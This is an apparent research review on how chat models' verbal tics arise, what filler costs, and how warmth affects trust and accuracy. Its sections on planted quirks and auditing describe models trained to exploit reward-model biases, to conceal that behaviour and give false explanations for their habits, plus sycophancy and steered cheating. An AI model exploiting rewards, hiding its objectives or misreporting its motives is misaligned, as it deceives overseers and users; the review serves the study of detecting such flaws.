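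A model can also change while its name stays the same, as Xiaomi's did in September 2026. DeepSeek's service name for V4 Pro now points to a version from August, so a complaint from May about V4 Pro's recurring dialogue and flattery refers to an earlier preview. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording the time of each response and using dated versions where developers offer them. SlopBench's published data doesn't include timestamps or temperatures, so its results are harder to compare with later ones.

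A model used as a judge may share the tic it is meant to detect. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, strongly favoured exclamation marks in Zhang and colleagues' paired test, so it might well find them appropriate in an audit. *Slop Guard* (2026), a developer's account of building a rule-based checker, calls it "a little circular" to have a model judge slop, and adds that such a judge can give the same text different scores. Averaging repeated scores would reduce this random variation but not a shared bias.

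A judge model that overlooks habits it shares with one of the models being compared can reverse the result. Suppose that 20% of model A's responses and 15% of model B's contain unwarranted praise. If the judge shares A's habits and detects only half of A's cases but 90% of B's, it will report 10% for A and 13.5% for B. Researchers can check for this bias by having people label a sample of responses from each model, then calculating the judge's error rate separately for A and B.

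## Working back from a quirk to its cause

A count can show that a model overuses a phrase without showing why. The overuse may come from the base model's training text, the examples used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a reward, the system prompt or the sampling settings. Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one of them at a time.

### Tests that separate the causes

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that would support it |
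|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Send the same requests with and without the prompt | The quirk disappears without the prompt |
| Sampling settings | Send the same requests at several temperatures | The phrase appears in nearly every answer at temperature 0 but far fewer at 1 |
| Base-model text | Have the base model and the post-trained model continue the same passages | The base model already overuses the phrase |
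| SFT examples | Compare checkpoints from before and after SFT, then retrain without the suspect examples | The quirk appears during SFT, and the retrained model lacks it |
| Reward | Score pairs of responses that differ only in the quirk, and compare checkpoints from before and after that stage | The version with the quirk scores higher, and the quirk becomes more common during the stage |

Anyone who can run a model directly can vary its system prompt and temperature, so it makes sense to rule those out first. The other tests need checkpoints, reward models or training data, which most developers keep private.

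Checkpoints show when a quirk became more common, but measuring each increase in percentage points can understate the effect of earlier training stages. Suppose a phrase opens 0.1% of the base model's answers, 2% after SFT and 40% after reinforcement learning. In percentage points, reinforcement learning accounts for 95% of the increase. But SFT multiplied the odds of the phrase by about 20 and reinforcement learning by about 33, so on that measure their contributions were much closer. If SFT hadn't made the phrase more common first, the same multiplication during reinforcement learning would have taken it from 0.1% to only about 3%.

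The training stage responsible can also differ between two sizes of the same model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how widely versions of OLMo 2 spread their probability over possible continuations of a story. In the 7-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced the spread by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. A result from one open model is therefore weak evidence of what happened in a commercial one.

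The most direct way to test whether training data causes a quirk is to remove the suspect examples and retrain the model. Any change to the data can alter a model's style, so the developer should also train a control model with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed, and ideally repeat both runs.

Finding the suspect data is also difficult. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied odd responses. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. They argue that developers assemble training data from separate chunks, and that the model learns each chunk's accidental patterns along with its intended lesson. For Tülu 3, an open model with published training data, they built a tool that takes an odd response, identifies the feature of the prompt that seems to have triggered it,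 and looks for SFT examples that pair this feature with the same behaviour.

Murray and colleagues traced many such failures to recognisable patterns in the SFT data, and checked that the patterns were the cause by experimenting with altered data. The failures were present in the finished model, after reinforcement learning, so later training doesn't necessarily remove a habit that began in SFT.

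### One template, several causes

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, applied several of these tests to the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human texts. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label 307 of the models' uses in context, then audited the labels. Only 1.3% of these uses were defective, while 52.8% were correct but unneeded, compared with 33.3% of 33 human uses.

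To test whether reward models favor the "not X, but Y" construction, researchers reordered it to "Y, not X" in each answer, keeping the content, and scored both versions with five open reward models. Where the contrast was unneeded, three of the models scored the original order higher in 68.3–76.8% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth had a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth preferred the reordered version. The three models' preference remained when both versions had the same score for general quality, so it probably wasn't a response to better writing.

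Two AI judges also compared the original with a version that kept only Y. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the original 0.630 when nothing in the context called for the contrast, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave it 0.519. Each judge's score was almost the same when the contrast was needed, so they seem to have responded to the form whether or not it was useful.

A reward could therefore spread the construction during training. But Peng and colleagues found that both SFT and preference optimisation tended to make it more common in open models, which suggests no single stage is responsible. The tests don't show what caused the habit in the five commercial models, whose developers may have used different reward models.

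### The em dash and Markdown

*The Last Fingerprint* proposes that language models' em dashes come partly from Markdown, which formats plain text with symbols such as # for a heading and * for emphasis. Much of the well-organised text online comes from sites that use Markdown, such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. Markdown doesn't use em dashes, but it marks list items with hyphens and separates sections with rows of hyphens. According to the paper, base models learn to use dashes as dividers, and this habit survives in ordinary prose because an em dash is also normal punctuation. Post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit.

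The paper tested twelve models from five developers, asking each for 1,000-word essays with and without an instruction to write flowing prose and avoid Markdown. The instruction removed nearly all headings, lists and bold type, but its effect on em dashes varied widely. A second test on four of the models added a ban on em dashes. The table gives em dashes per thousand words in that test.

| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
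|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| No Markdown | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| No Markdown or em dashes | 0 | 0 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

The paper treats the dashes that survived the Markdown ban as evidence for its theory, but they would probably have survived even if they had nothing to do with Markdown, since an instruction to avoid headings gives a model no particular reason to change its punctuation. Claude Opus 4.6 is arguably better evidence of a link, because a Markdown ban that didn't mention dashes removed almost all of them. But the request for "flowing prose" could have changed its punctuation directly. Counting semicolons and brackets in the same essays would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the paper counted only em dashes and formatting.

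In the paper's figures for unrestricted essays, models that used more Markdown also tended to use more em dashes, with a correlation of about 0.57. With only twelve models, that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and models from the same company aren't independent data points.

The paper's small comparison of the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B adds little evidence. The base version produced four em dashes and the instruct version produced none. The base version's rate was 0.49 per thousand words, compared with an average of 3.23 in the paper's baseline of eight published human essays. If both versions used dashes at the same rate, chance alone would put all four in the base version's text about 5% of the time.

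The tests give good evidence that post-training strongly affects how often models use em dashes. Models from different companies presumably all learned from a great deal of Markdown, yet their unrestricted rates ranged from zero for two Llama models to 10.62 for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's rate fell to 1.43 with GPT-5.4. The paper also cites a post in which Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had adjusted the frequency of em dashes in response to users' preferences.

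It is still unclear where models' em dash habit began. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has suggested that they picked it up from digitised nineteenth-century books, written when em dashes were most popular. Raters may also have rewarded the dash because it looks educated. The paper acknowledges that both could contribute and that its own theory is hard to falsify, because it would attribute a high rate of em dashes to post-training amplifying the habit and a low rate to post-training suppressing it.

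A better test of the Markdown theory would be to train two small base models on the same text, one with the Markdown formatting intact and one with it removed. If the theory is right, the model trained without Markdown should use fewer em dashes even before post-training. Removing old books instead would test Goedecke's explanation. To test whether reward models favour dashes, researchers could have them score pairs of sentences that differ only in a dash.

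### Claude's "genuinely"

In early 2026, a forum user pointed out that "genuine" and "genuinely" occur 46 times in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and that Claude Opus kept using these words despite the chat app's instructions not to. The constitution has roughly 26,000 words, so the two words occur about 1.8 times per thousand words.

The user suggested that reinforcement learning had caused the habit. If Anthropic used a model to score responses against the constitution, that model might have given higher scores to responses that sounded like the constitution, as well as to those that followed its principles. Training would then have rewarded the constitution's vocabulary wherever it didn't make the rest of the answer worse.

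The user offered this as plausible but not established, and conceded that the reward could have come from elsewhere. The causation could also run the other way. An AI that already overused "genuinely" may have written much of the constitution, which the user thought was the most likely explanation for how often the word appears there. Or the people who wrote it may have liked the word.

Other forum users said they noticed the habit in Claude Sonnet 4.5, before Anthropic published the constitution. The constitution could still be the cause, because Anthropic could have trained on an earlier version. Some thought Gemini 3 and GPT-5 also overused the word, which would point to a cause that several companies share. Nobody in the discussion gave counts from a fair sample of any model's output.

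The constitution could also have caused the habit in a simpler way, because Anthropic used the document in supervised learning too. A model that learns to predict a text full of "genuinely" may use the word more often without being rewarded for it.

A match on one word is weak evidence, because the user chose it after noticing it in both places. A long document uses many words unusually often and a chat model has many tics, so some overlap is likely by chance. One commenter offered a second example, saying that Claude often began its last paragraph with "Honestly", which the commenter counted 55 times in the document. It would be more convincing if most of the words that are unusually common in the constitution had also become more common in Claude's output. Outsiders could check this by comparing models from before and after Anthropic adopted the constitution.

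Anthropic could test whether the reward favors "genuinely" by deleting the word from responses where the meaning allows and having the scoring model grade both versions. It could then repeat the grading with a paraphrased constitution that never uses the word. If the versions with "genuinely" scored higher only under the original constitution, its wording would be the likely cause of the higher scores. To find out whether the reward or the supervised learning produced the habit, Anthropic would need to train models with the original constitution in one stage and the paraphrase in the other.

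### Quirks that researchers planted

Researchers can check whether these methods work by planting a quirk in a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model that exploited about 50 invented biases in reward models. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, whatever the dish, and to Portuguese text with excessive exclamation marks.

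Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They trained it in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on synthetic documents that described 52 biases as real research findings.
2. They had it answer each of many ordinary prompts six times, four of them with instructions to maximise the reward model's score. They counted how many biases each answer exploited, then used DPO to train the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest.
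3. They used DPO again to teach it to conceal what it was doing.

To test whether the model would also learn to exploit biases it hadn't been trained on, the researchers kept five biases out of the second stage by removing any answer in which one of them was relevant. They then wrote 100 prompts for each of these five and for five of the biases used in training. DPO made the model exploit both groups more often. Fine-tuning the model on only the high-scoring answers made it exploit the trained biases more often than before, but the held-out ones less often.

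They suspect that their filter caused the difference. If it let through some answers where a held-out bias was relevant but the model hadn't exploited it, fine-tuning would teach the model not to exploit that bias. DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, so a pair in which neither exploited the held-out bias would teach the model little about it. In every pair, though, the better answer exploited more biases than the other.

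So the habit spread to biases the model had not been trained to exploit, although the first stage had included text about all of them. In a stricter test, researchers added news articles describing new biases to the conversation. They checked whether the model exploited a bias more when the article attributed it to reward models than when it attributed it to another source, such as an academic reviewer. The Llama version showed only a small increase, which could be due to chance. For the original version, built on Claude Haiku, the gap between the two conditions widened by 11 percentage points over training.

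The experiment also shows why a model's own explanation is poor evidence of a cause. The model had an odd habit of giving probabilities both as percentages and as odds. Before the third stage, its explanation when a user asked about the habit was that the reward models used in training were biased. The third stage left the habit in place but changed the explanation, which was now that the model found the format helpful.

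### How well auditors find them

Marks and colleagues asked four teams of people to investigate the original model without telling them what was wrong with it, and three teams discovered its hidden objective. Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Agents often fixated on an early theory. Running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

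Tools for examining the model's internal activations and searching its training data were important to these successes. Outsiders investigating a commercial model's tics usually have neither. The result may also somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had used the same model while developing them.

Anthropic published the full record of one investigation, in which the agent was much better at finding habits than at explaining them. It listed 139 behaviours, including the overuse of exclamation marks in Portuguese (number 38). Many entries overlapped, and others were common faults of chat models, such as giving several examples when one would do. The agent's explanation of the cause also kept changing. It first proposed that the reward model had a commercial bias, then found the invented research in the training data, and finally claimed with 95% confidence that the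 cause was a much wider body of fabricated content.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers taught each model one of 14 behaviours, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

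The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write a large and varied set of texts for the target model to continue. Tools for reading activations helped with some models but never matched the best prompting tools. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent found it in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents, the easiest type, and 22.2% on models trained on example conversations, the hardest.

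In one of the 14 behaviours, the model became drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Counting exclamation marks in single replies would miss this change. The agent received transcript summaries that plainly described the rising enthusiasm, but it mistook the behaviour for sycophancy. An earlier agent at Anthropic found 7 of 10 quirks planted in test models, including a similar one, but its own messages also became more enthusiastic.

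Planted quirks may be easier to trace than natural ones, a limitation Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. A few thousand examples aimed at one behaviour can leave clear marks in a model's activations, while an ordinary tic may come from small biases spread across several stages of training. The researchers' audits also only had to identify the behaviour, which is easier than finding the data or reward that produced it.

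### Whether a visible tic points to a hidden flaw

Tracing a tic to a reward shows that the reward measured something unintended. In OpenAI's goblin audit, for example, a reward meant for a playful personality also favoured the names of creatures. The forum user who raised the tic "genuinely" argued more broadly that if training against the constitution produced this visible side effect, it has surely produced others that are harder to detect.

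Some evidence supports this view. In the rebuilt planted model, training on some biases also made the model exploit others more. In April 2025, some testers thought a version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, and some of them worried mainly about its tone. That version turned out to be seriously sycophantic. The same training stage can also affect both style and safety. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared checkpoints on several measures, some as harmless as the amount of bold type, and found that DPO raised OLMo 3 7B's rate of harmful responses to certain role-play prompts from 39.3% to 70.0%.

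A tic is evidence of a hidden flaw only if it is more common in models that have the flaw than in models that don't. Nearly every chat model has some tic, so finding one is weak evidence. Suppose that 20% of models have a serious hidden flaw, and that tics appear in 95% of those and 90% of the rest. Seeing a tic then raises the probability of a flaw only from 20% to 20.9%.

The planted models can't show how often tics and harmful flaws occur together in ordinary training, because researchers chose the planted behaviours separately. The AuditBench model that became more enthusiastic had no other planted flaw, and a model with a planted loyalty to Russia's interests had no planted tic. The rebuilt model's biases did occur together, but its training documents had explicitly presented them as one group.

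A model without tics isn't necessarily safe. A developer can suppress the word "genuinely" with an instruction or a filter and leave the reward that caused it unchanged. When Sofroniew and colleagues made Claude cheat more by strengthening its "desperate" vector, its writing sometimes showed no sign of the change.

Developers can learn more from a tic once they know its cause. If the model picked up a phrase from another model's SFT examples, the phrase may reveal little beyond where the examples came from. If a reward favoured the phrase by mistake, the developer can test other responses that scored highly on the same reward for unsupported claims or false agreement.

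## What filler costs in tokens

Developers who build on a commercial chat model pay for every token it writes, including filler in the answer and usually in the reasoning trace as well. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026) says that Anthropic charges the same rate for Opus 5's reasoning as for its answers. Developers may also pay for the same filler again as input, because the software normally sends the earlier turns of a conversation back to the model with each new message.

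### The price of a stock phrase

Anthropic's product page *Claude Opus 5.5* lists the model, launched in September 2026, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose each reply contains 45 tokens of filler, or about 34 words, enough for a compliment at the start and an offer of help at the end. Ten replies then contain 450 tokens of filler, which cost $0.009 as output.

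The model re-reads 45 of those tokens before its second reply, 90 before its third and 405 before its tenth, which adds up to 2,025 tokens of input, or $0.0081. In general, a conversation with *n* replies and *f* tokens of filler in each has

output filler = *n* × *f*, and re-read filler = *f* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

The output grows in proportion to the number of replies, but the re-reading grows roughly with the square of the number of replies. At these prices, output and re-reading cost the same in a conversation of 11 replies, and re-reading costs more in longer ones.

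Caching can lower this cost by storing the intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens to reuse them, so the 2,025 tokens would cost about $0.0004 at that rate. But the model has to process each reply's filler once before those results exist, so 405 of the tokens cost at least the full input price, and the total is nearer $0.002. Some providers also charge extra for storing text. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, lists $12.50 per million tokens for this, compared with $10 for ordinary input.

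These amounts matter only at scale. At a million replies a day, 45 tokens of filler per reply would cost $900 a day in output on Opus 5.5 and $2,250 on GPT-6 Astra, where output costs $50 per million tokens. Filler would make up 15% of the output bill for answers if the average answer had 300 tokens, and 3% if it had 1,500.

### How much of an answer is filler

The 45-token figure is an assumption. No published study appears to measure what share of ordinary answers consists of stock phrases. The closest measurement is in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), in which Borisov, Gröger and colleagues tested 76 models on 304 requests that need only a very short answer. These included unclear messages such as "help", factual questions, and requests for a single line of code. For each request, they wrote the shortest correct, clear answer, then counted how many more characters each model used.

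Each model's average is the mean of its median excess for three kinds of request. The ten most concise models averaged 23 to 90 characters, or roughly 5 to 20 tokens, and the other 66 were wordier. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came ninth, typically added 190 characters to its answers to unclear messages, 50 to factual answers and 21 to code. So 45 tokens, or about 200 characters, is a plausible amount of excess for a short exchange.

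But much of this excess isn't stock phrases. When asked for the largest planet, several models named Jupiter and added its diameter, which some users would find interesting. Even "The largest planet is Jupiter" counts as too long, because the researchers' answer is just "Jupiter". The test is also a poor guide to filler in longer answers.

Borisov and colleagues report that newer models tended to be slightly wordier. The correlation between release date and excess length was 0.21 across 57 models, so release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and the correlation could easily be due to chance. The most concise model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023. None of the models was released after 2025, so the ranking may not describe current ones.

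### Why answers grow longer in training

*Elongation*, a short online explainer, gives two reasons why answers get longer during reinforcement learning. The first is that reward models learn to score longer answers higher because raters prefer them. The second is that when the reward depends only on a correct answer, longer reasoning gives the model more chances to find it.

The preference for length can be weak. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen responses were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the model chose the longest response 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The paper concludes that length was not the main influence on the choices. However, RLHF can greatly amplify a small leaning towards length in the preference data, as it did in a 2024 study cited by *Reward Bias Substitution*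 (2026).

Not every reward model has this leaning. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on pairs of right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, with one solution in each pair much wordier than the other. Four were more accurate when the right solution was the concise one. One of these, based on Qwen, chose correctly 84.9% of the time when the right solution was concise and 71.0% when it was wordy. The fifth model, based on DeBERTa, chose correctly 49.5% of the time when the right solution was concise and 83.7% when it was wordy.

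AI judges also differ in whether they prefer padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had four of them compare answers with padded versions of the same answers. On a scale where 0 means no preference, three favoured the padded versions by between 0.24 and 0.44, while Claude slightly favoured the originals, at −0.12. All four usually rated complete answers above truncated ones, so the three that favoured padding weren't judging by length alone.

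Answers can also get longer when developers replace general preferences with a checklist. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study in which criteria for what an answer should contain made up 90.2% of the weight in such checklists. Longer answers met more of these criteria but did no better on criteria for what to leave out.

Extra reasoning raises the chance of success on tasks with checkable answers. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 40% chance of success, and the model can detect when it has succeeded. It will solve the problem 40% of the time with one attempt, 64% with two and 78% with three. If the reward ignores length, the third attempt raises the expected reward however many tokens it takes.

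*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. At a temperature of 0.6, the share of responses that reached the length limit rose from 17.8% before training to 29.1% after it. Some of the extra text probably wasn't useful reasoning, because the word "wait" rose from 5.1 to 76.5 occurrences per thousand tokens, which suggests that some responses were stuck in loops.

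Reinforcement learning made responses shorter in another of their experiments. They first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on worked solutions full of "wait", after which 48.4% of its responses reached a limit of 3,072 tokens and so earned no reward. Reinforcement learning then cut the average response from 2,466 tokens to 767, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Whether a reward for correctness lengthens responses therefore depends partly on how often the model reaches the token limit.

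### Taking "wait" out of the reasoning

Reasoning traces can be thousands of tokens long, so shortening them could save far more tokens than removing a polite opening. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to do this called NoWait, which needs no retraining. The researchers listed 17 words that often appear when a model reconsiders a step, including "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also ordinary words such as "but" and "check". During generation, NoWait gives every token containing one of these words a very low score, so the model almost never chooses it. The researchers excluded accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

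The table shows results on the 2025 AIME problems and on EMMA-mini, a test of reasoning about images.

| Model | Test | Average tokens, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 15,240 → 10,548 (−31%) | 66.7% → 68.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 16,257 → 12,490 (−23%) | 59.3% → 62.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 14,987 → 12,930 (−14%) | 66.7% → 64.4% |
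| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | EMMA-mini | 5,734 → 2,269 (−60%) | 34.8% → 27.5% |
| QvQ-72B-Preview | EMMA-mini | 2,097 → 1,554 (−26%) | 32.0% → 28.0% |

The 4,692 tokens saved on each of QwQ-32B's AIME problems would cost about $0.09 at Opus 5.5's output price, more than the assumed filler in 100 ordinary replies. The saving comes mostly from the checking that would have followed the banned words, and very little comes from the words themselves. Kou and colleagues found that many reasoning models write "wait" three to five times per thousand tokens, which would be about 60 times in one of QwQ-32B's normal AIME traces. In one example, Qwen3-32B worked through essentially the same algebra five times in its normal trace, but made two brief checks with NoWait.

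The changes in accuracy on AIME are too small to mean much. Each model attempted the test's 30 problems five times, so a change of two percentage points is only three answers out of 150. The losses on EMMA-mini were larger. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by more than 12 points in smaller Qwen3 models that had learned to reason by imitating larger ones. They suggest that these models rely on the banned words because the words are part of the pattern the models learned to copy.

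Later work partly confirms these results. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) blocked a longer list of words in two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 41.5% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on school mathematics. On AIME 2024, the larger model's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 23.4%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's fell from 15.1% to 10.1%. Blocking random words gave lower accuracy in both models, so the effect depended on the choice of words.

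Yu and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, well below the usual length of the AIME traces in Wang and colleagues' tests. Some of the gains may have come from responses that now finished before the limit rather than from better reasoning. Yu and colleagues didn't report how much text the method saved, but they found that models still checked and revised their work without the blocked words, which helps explain why the ban often does little harm.

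Models can also learn to reason well while rarely using "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models in which the word was almost absent. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points, and the word remained very rare in 17 of the runs.

"Wait" can still be useful in models that have learned it. In another test, Kou and colleagues gave their trained OLMo 3 model the beginning of a solution, either correct or with an arithmetic error added, and had it continue. It wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of cases with an error and 25.4% of cases without one. Banning the word would remove the false alarms, but might also make the model miss some real errors.

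*Oops, Wait* (2026) makes a related distinction based on when the word appears. Uses before a sudden jump in the answer's probability tend to extend or correct the reasoning, while uses after it only re-check the answer. Removing only the later uses should be safer, but a ban on the word removes both. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) proposes keeping the words and using them as signals to check whether the model has reasoned enough to answer. The paper claims large savings without losing accuracy and says that NoWait can disrupt reasoning, though the paper is promoting a competing method.

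*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that long traces with many second thoughts were also more often wrong on AIME problems, in the same two distilled models that Yu and colleagues used. But hard problems lead to both more checking and more mistakes, so the correlation doesn't show that the checking caused the errors.

### When shorter text is harder to read

A model can also save tokens by packing more meaning into each sentence, which may make the text harder to read. In a Hacker News post from 22 September 2026, quoted by Wu and colleagues, a user complained that GPT-6 Astra's prose was denser and harder to read than that of earlier GPT models. The user suspected that OpenAI was trying to save tokens, but offered no evidence for this and didn't include full prompts or outputs.

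Astra does seem to use fewer tokens than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison had both models draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and Astra used significantly fewer tokens at every reasoning level, though a drawing test doesn't show whether the same is true of prose. Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens and Sol's costs $30, so Astra's is cheaper for a given task only if it uses less than 60% as many tokens.

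The blog post *GPT-6 Astra* shows a more extreme case, a technical message from one Astra agent to another in which many words ran together without spaces. Because the recipient was another agent, readability may not have mattered for the task, but it would matter to anyone checking the agents' work. Complaints like these aren't limited to OpenAI's models. Wu and colleagues describe a V2EX discussion in which a user criticised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for invented expressions and convoluted sentences, but praised several technical tasks it had completed.

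These individual impressions don't show how common the problem is, but they do point to a weakness in measuring filler by length. A model could improve its score on Borisov and colleagues' measure by replacing a clear sentence with a shorter, obscure one. Saving tokens doesn't have to make prose harder to read, though. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens per task than Opus 5 and communicates more clearly, and some users quoted by Wu and colleagues also find its writing clearer.

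When people read the output, their time can easily cost more than the tokens. Someone who reads 240 words a minute spends about eight seconds on 45 tokens of filler. If that person's time is worth $30 an hour, those seconds cost $0.07, nearly 80 times the $0.0009 the developer pays for those tokens. Many people skip stock phrases, which would reduce this cost. By the same arithmetic, if cutting 45 tokens from an explanation makes it take even one second longer to understand, the reader loses more than the developer saves.

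## What quirks do to users' trust

Users can like a chat model's answers without trusting them. Preference ratings measure liking, so researchers need separate questions to measure trust, the belief that a model is reliable or honest. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), for instance, participants rated "I enjoyed using the chatbot" and "The chatbot is reliable" on separate scales. Users can also trust answers that are wrong, so a questionnaire can't show whether their trust is justified unless researchers also check which answers were right.

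Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a user accepts 85% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. The user then accepts a wrong answer 17% of the time (0.20 × 0.85). If a friendlier version is right 73% of the time and the user accepts 90% of its answers, this rises to 24% (0.27 × 0.90). The user is worse off with the friendlier version despite liking and trusting it more. A user who finds a model's tone irritating may make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers.

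### Whether people like a human-like tone

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measured how human a text sounds by using GPT-2, an early language model, to compare two probabilities. For a text *s*, the score is

T(s) = log( P("He said" or "She said", followed by *s*) / P("It said", followed by *s*) )

"Hello!" scores above zero, because people say hello more often than things do, while a piece of computer code scores below zero.

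The researchers then compared preferred and rejected responses to the same prompts in five preference datasets. In all five, the preferred responses sounded less human on average. The gap was largest in PRISM, at about 4%. For greetings, the preferred responses sounded about 3% more human, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

These responses differed in more than tone. The more human-sounding ones tended to be shorter and less analytical, and Chen and colleagues found that PRISM's participants gave longer answers higher scores. Some of the rejected responses were also simply bad. For example, one model said it was 30 when asked its age.

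A more controlled comparison found little preference either way. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B to sound less human, then chose 500 prompts where the difference was clear. Three people compared the two models' answers to each prompt. The majority chose the less human-sounding answer for 40% of prompts and the original model's for 36%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The raters' comments suggest that their tastes differed despite this near-tie. Some liked the original model for being "friendly" and "engaging", while others found it "too friendly" or preferred answers that were "less wordy". One wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry", on the grounds that an AI doesn't feel things. For that rater, at least, canned empathy made the model seem less sincere. But the raters chose between responses and did not rate their trust in either model.

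### How warmth affects trust and accuracy

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) measured trust directly. The 115 participants, whose average age was about 21, talked to a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 of them, the researchers used prompts to set the chatbot's warmth and competence each to minimal, medium or maximal, in all nine combinations. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges. The table shows how much the average ratings changed.

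| Change in the chatbot | Trust | Usefulness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, minimal to medium | +1.97 | +2.56 | No significant effect |
| Competence, medium to maximal | +0.34 | +0.45 | No significant effect |
| Warmth, minimal to medium | +0.54 | +0.67 | +1.02 |
| Warmth, medium to maximal | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Warmth increased trust, but making an already fairly friendly chatbot friendlier had no measurable effect. Competence had a much larger effect, though the size of each effect depends on how the prompts changed the chatbot's behavior. For example, a chatbot told to be incompetent may fail more obviously than one told to be cold. Participants also saw all nine versions in one study, which probably made the differences more noticeable.

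Warmth can also make a model less accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions, partly by signalling trustworthiness. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style while keeping the content the same, then fine-tuned five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the results.

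The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% on tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions, and warmth training added 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user said they were feeling down and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, but the warm model expressed sympathy and agreed with the claim.

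The paper's headline figure is an increase of 10 to 30 points. Since the average for plain questions was only 7.4, the higher figures must come from particular models or conditions.

Fine-tuning itself doesn't seem to have caused the errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same conversations, their error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Asking a model in its system prompt to be warm also reduced accuracy, but less consistently. The warm models did about as well as the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one drop in the smallest model's score, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

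Emoji also cannot explain the result. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the instructions for the warm rewrites banned emoji and limited filler words. A model can evidently become warm enough to make more mistakes without using the most obvious marks of enthusiasm.

Together, these studies suggest that warmth can make people trust a model more while making the model less accurate. But Kadambi and colleagues didn't check whether participants' trust was justified, and Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test whether users would believe the extra errors. To show how often warmth leads people to accept a wrong answer, a single experiment would have to measure both the model's errors and whether users believe them.

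### When a model takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in which the model approves of what the user has done. They report that the 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

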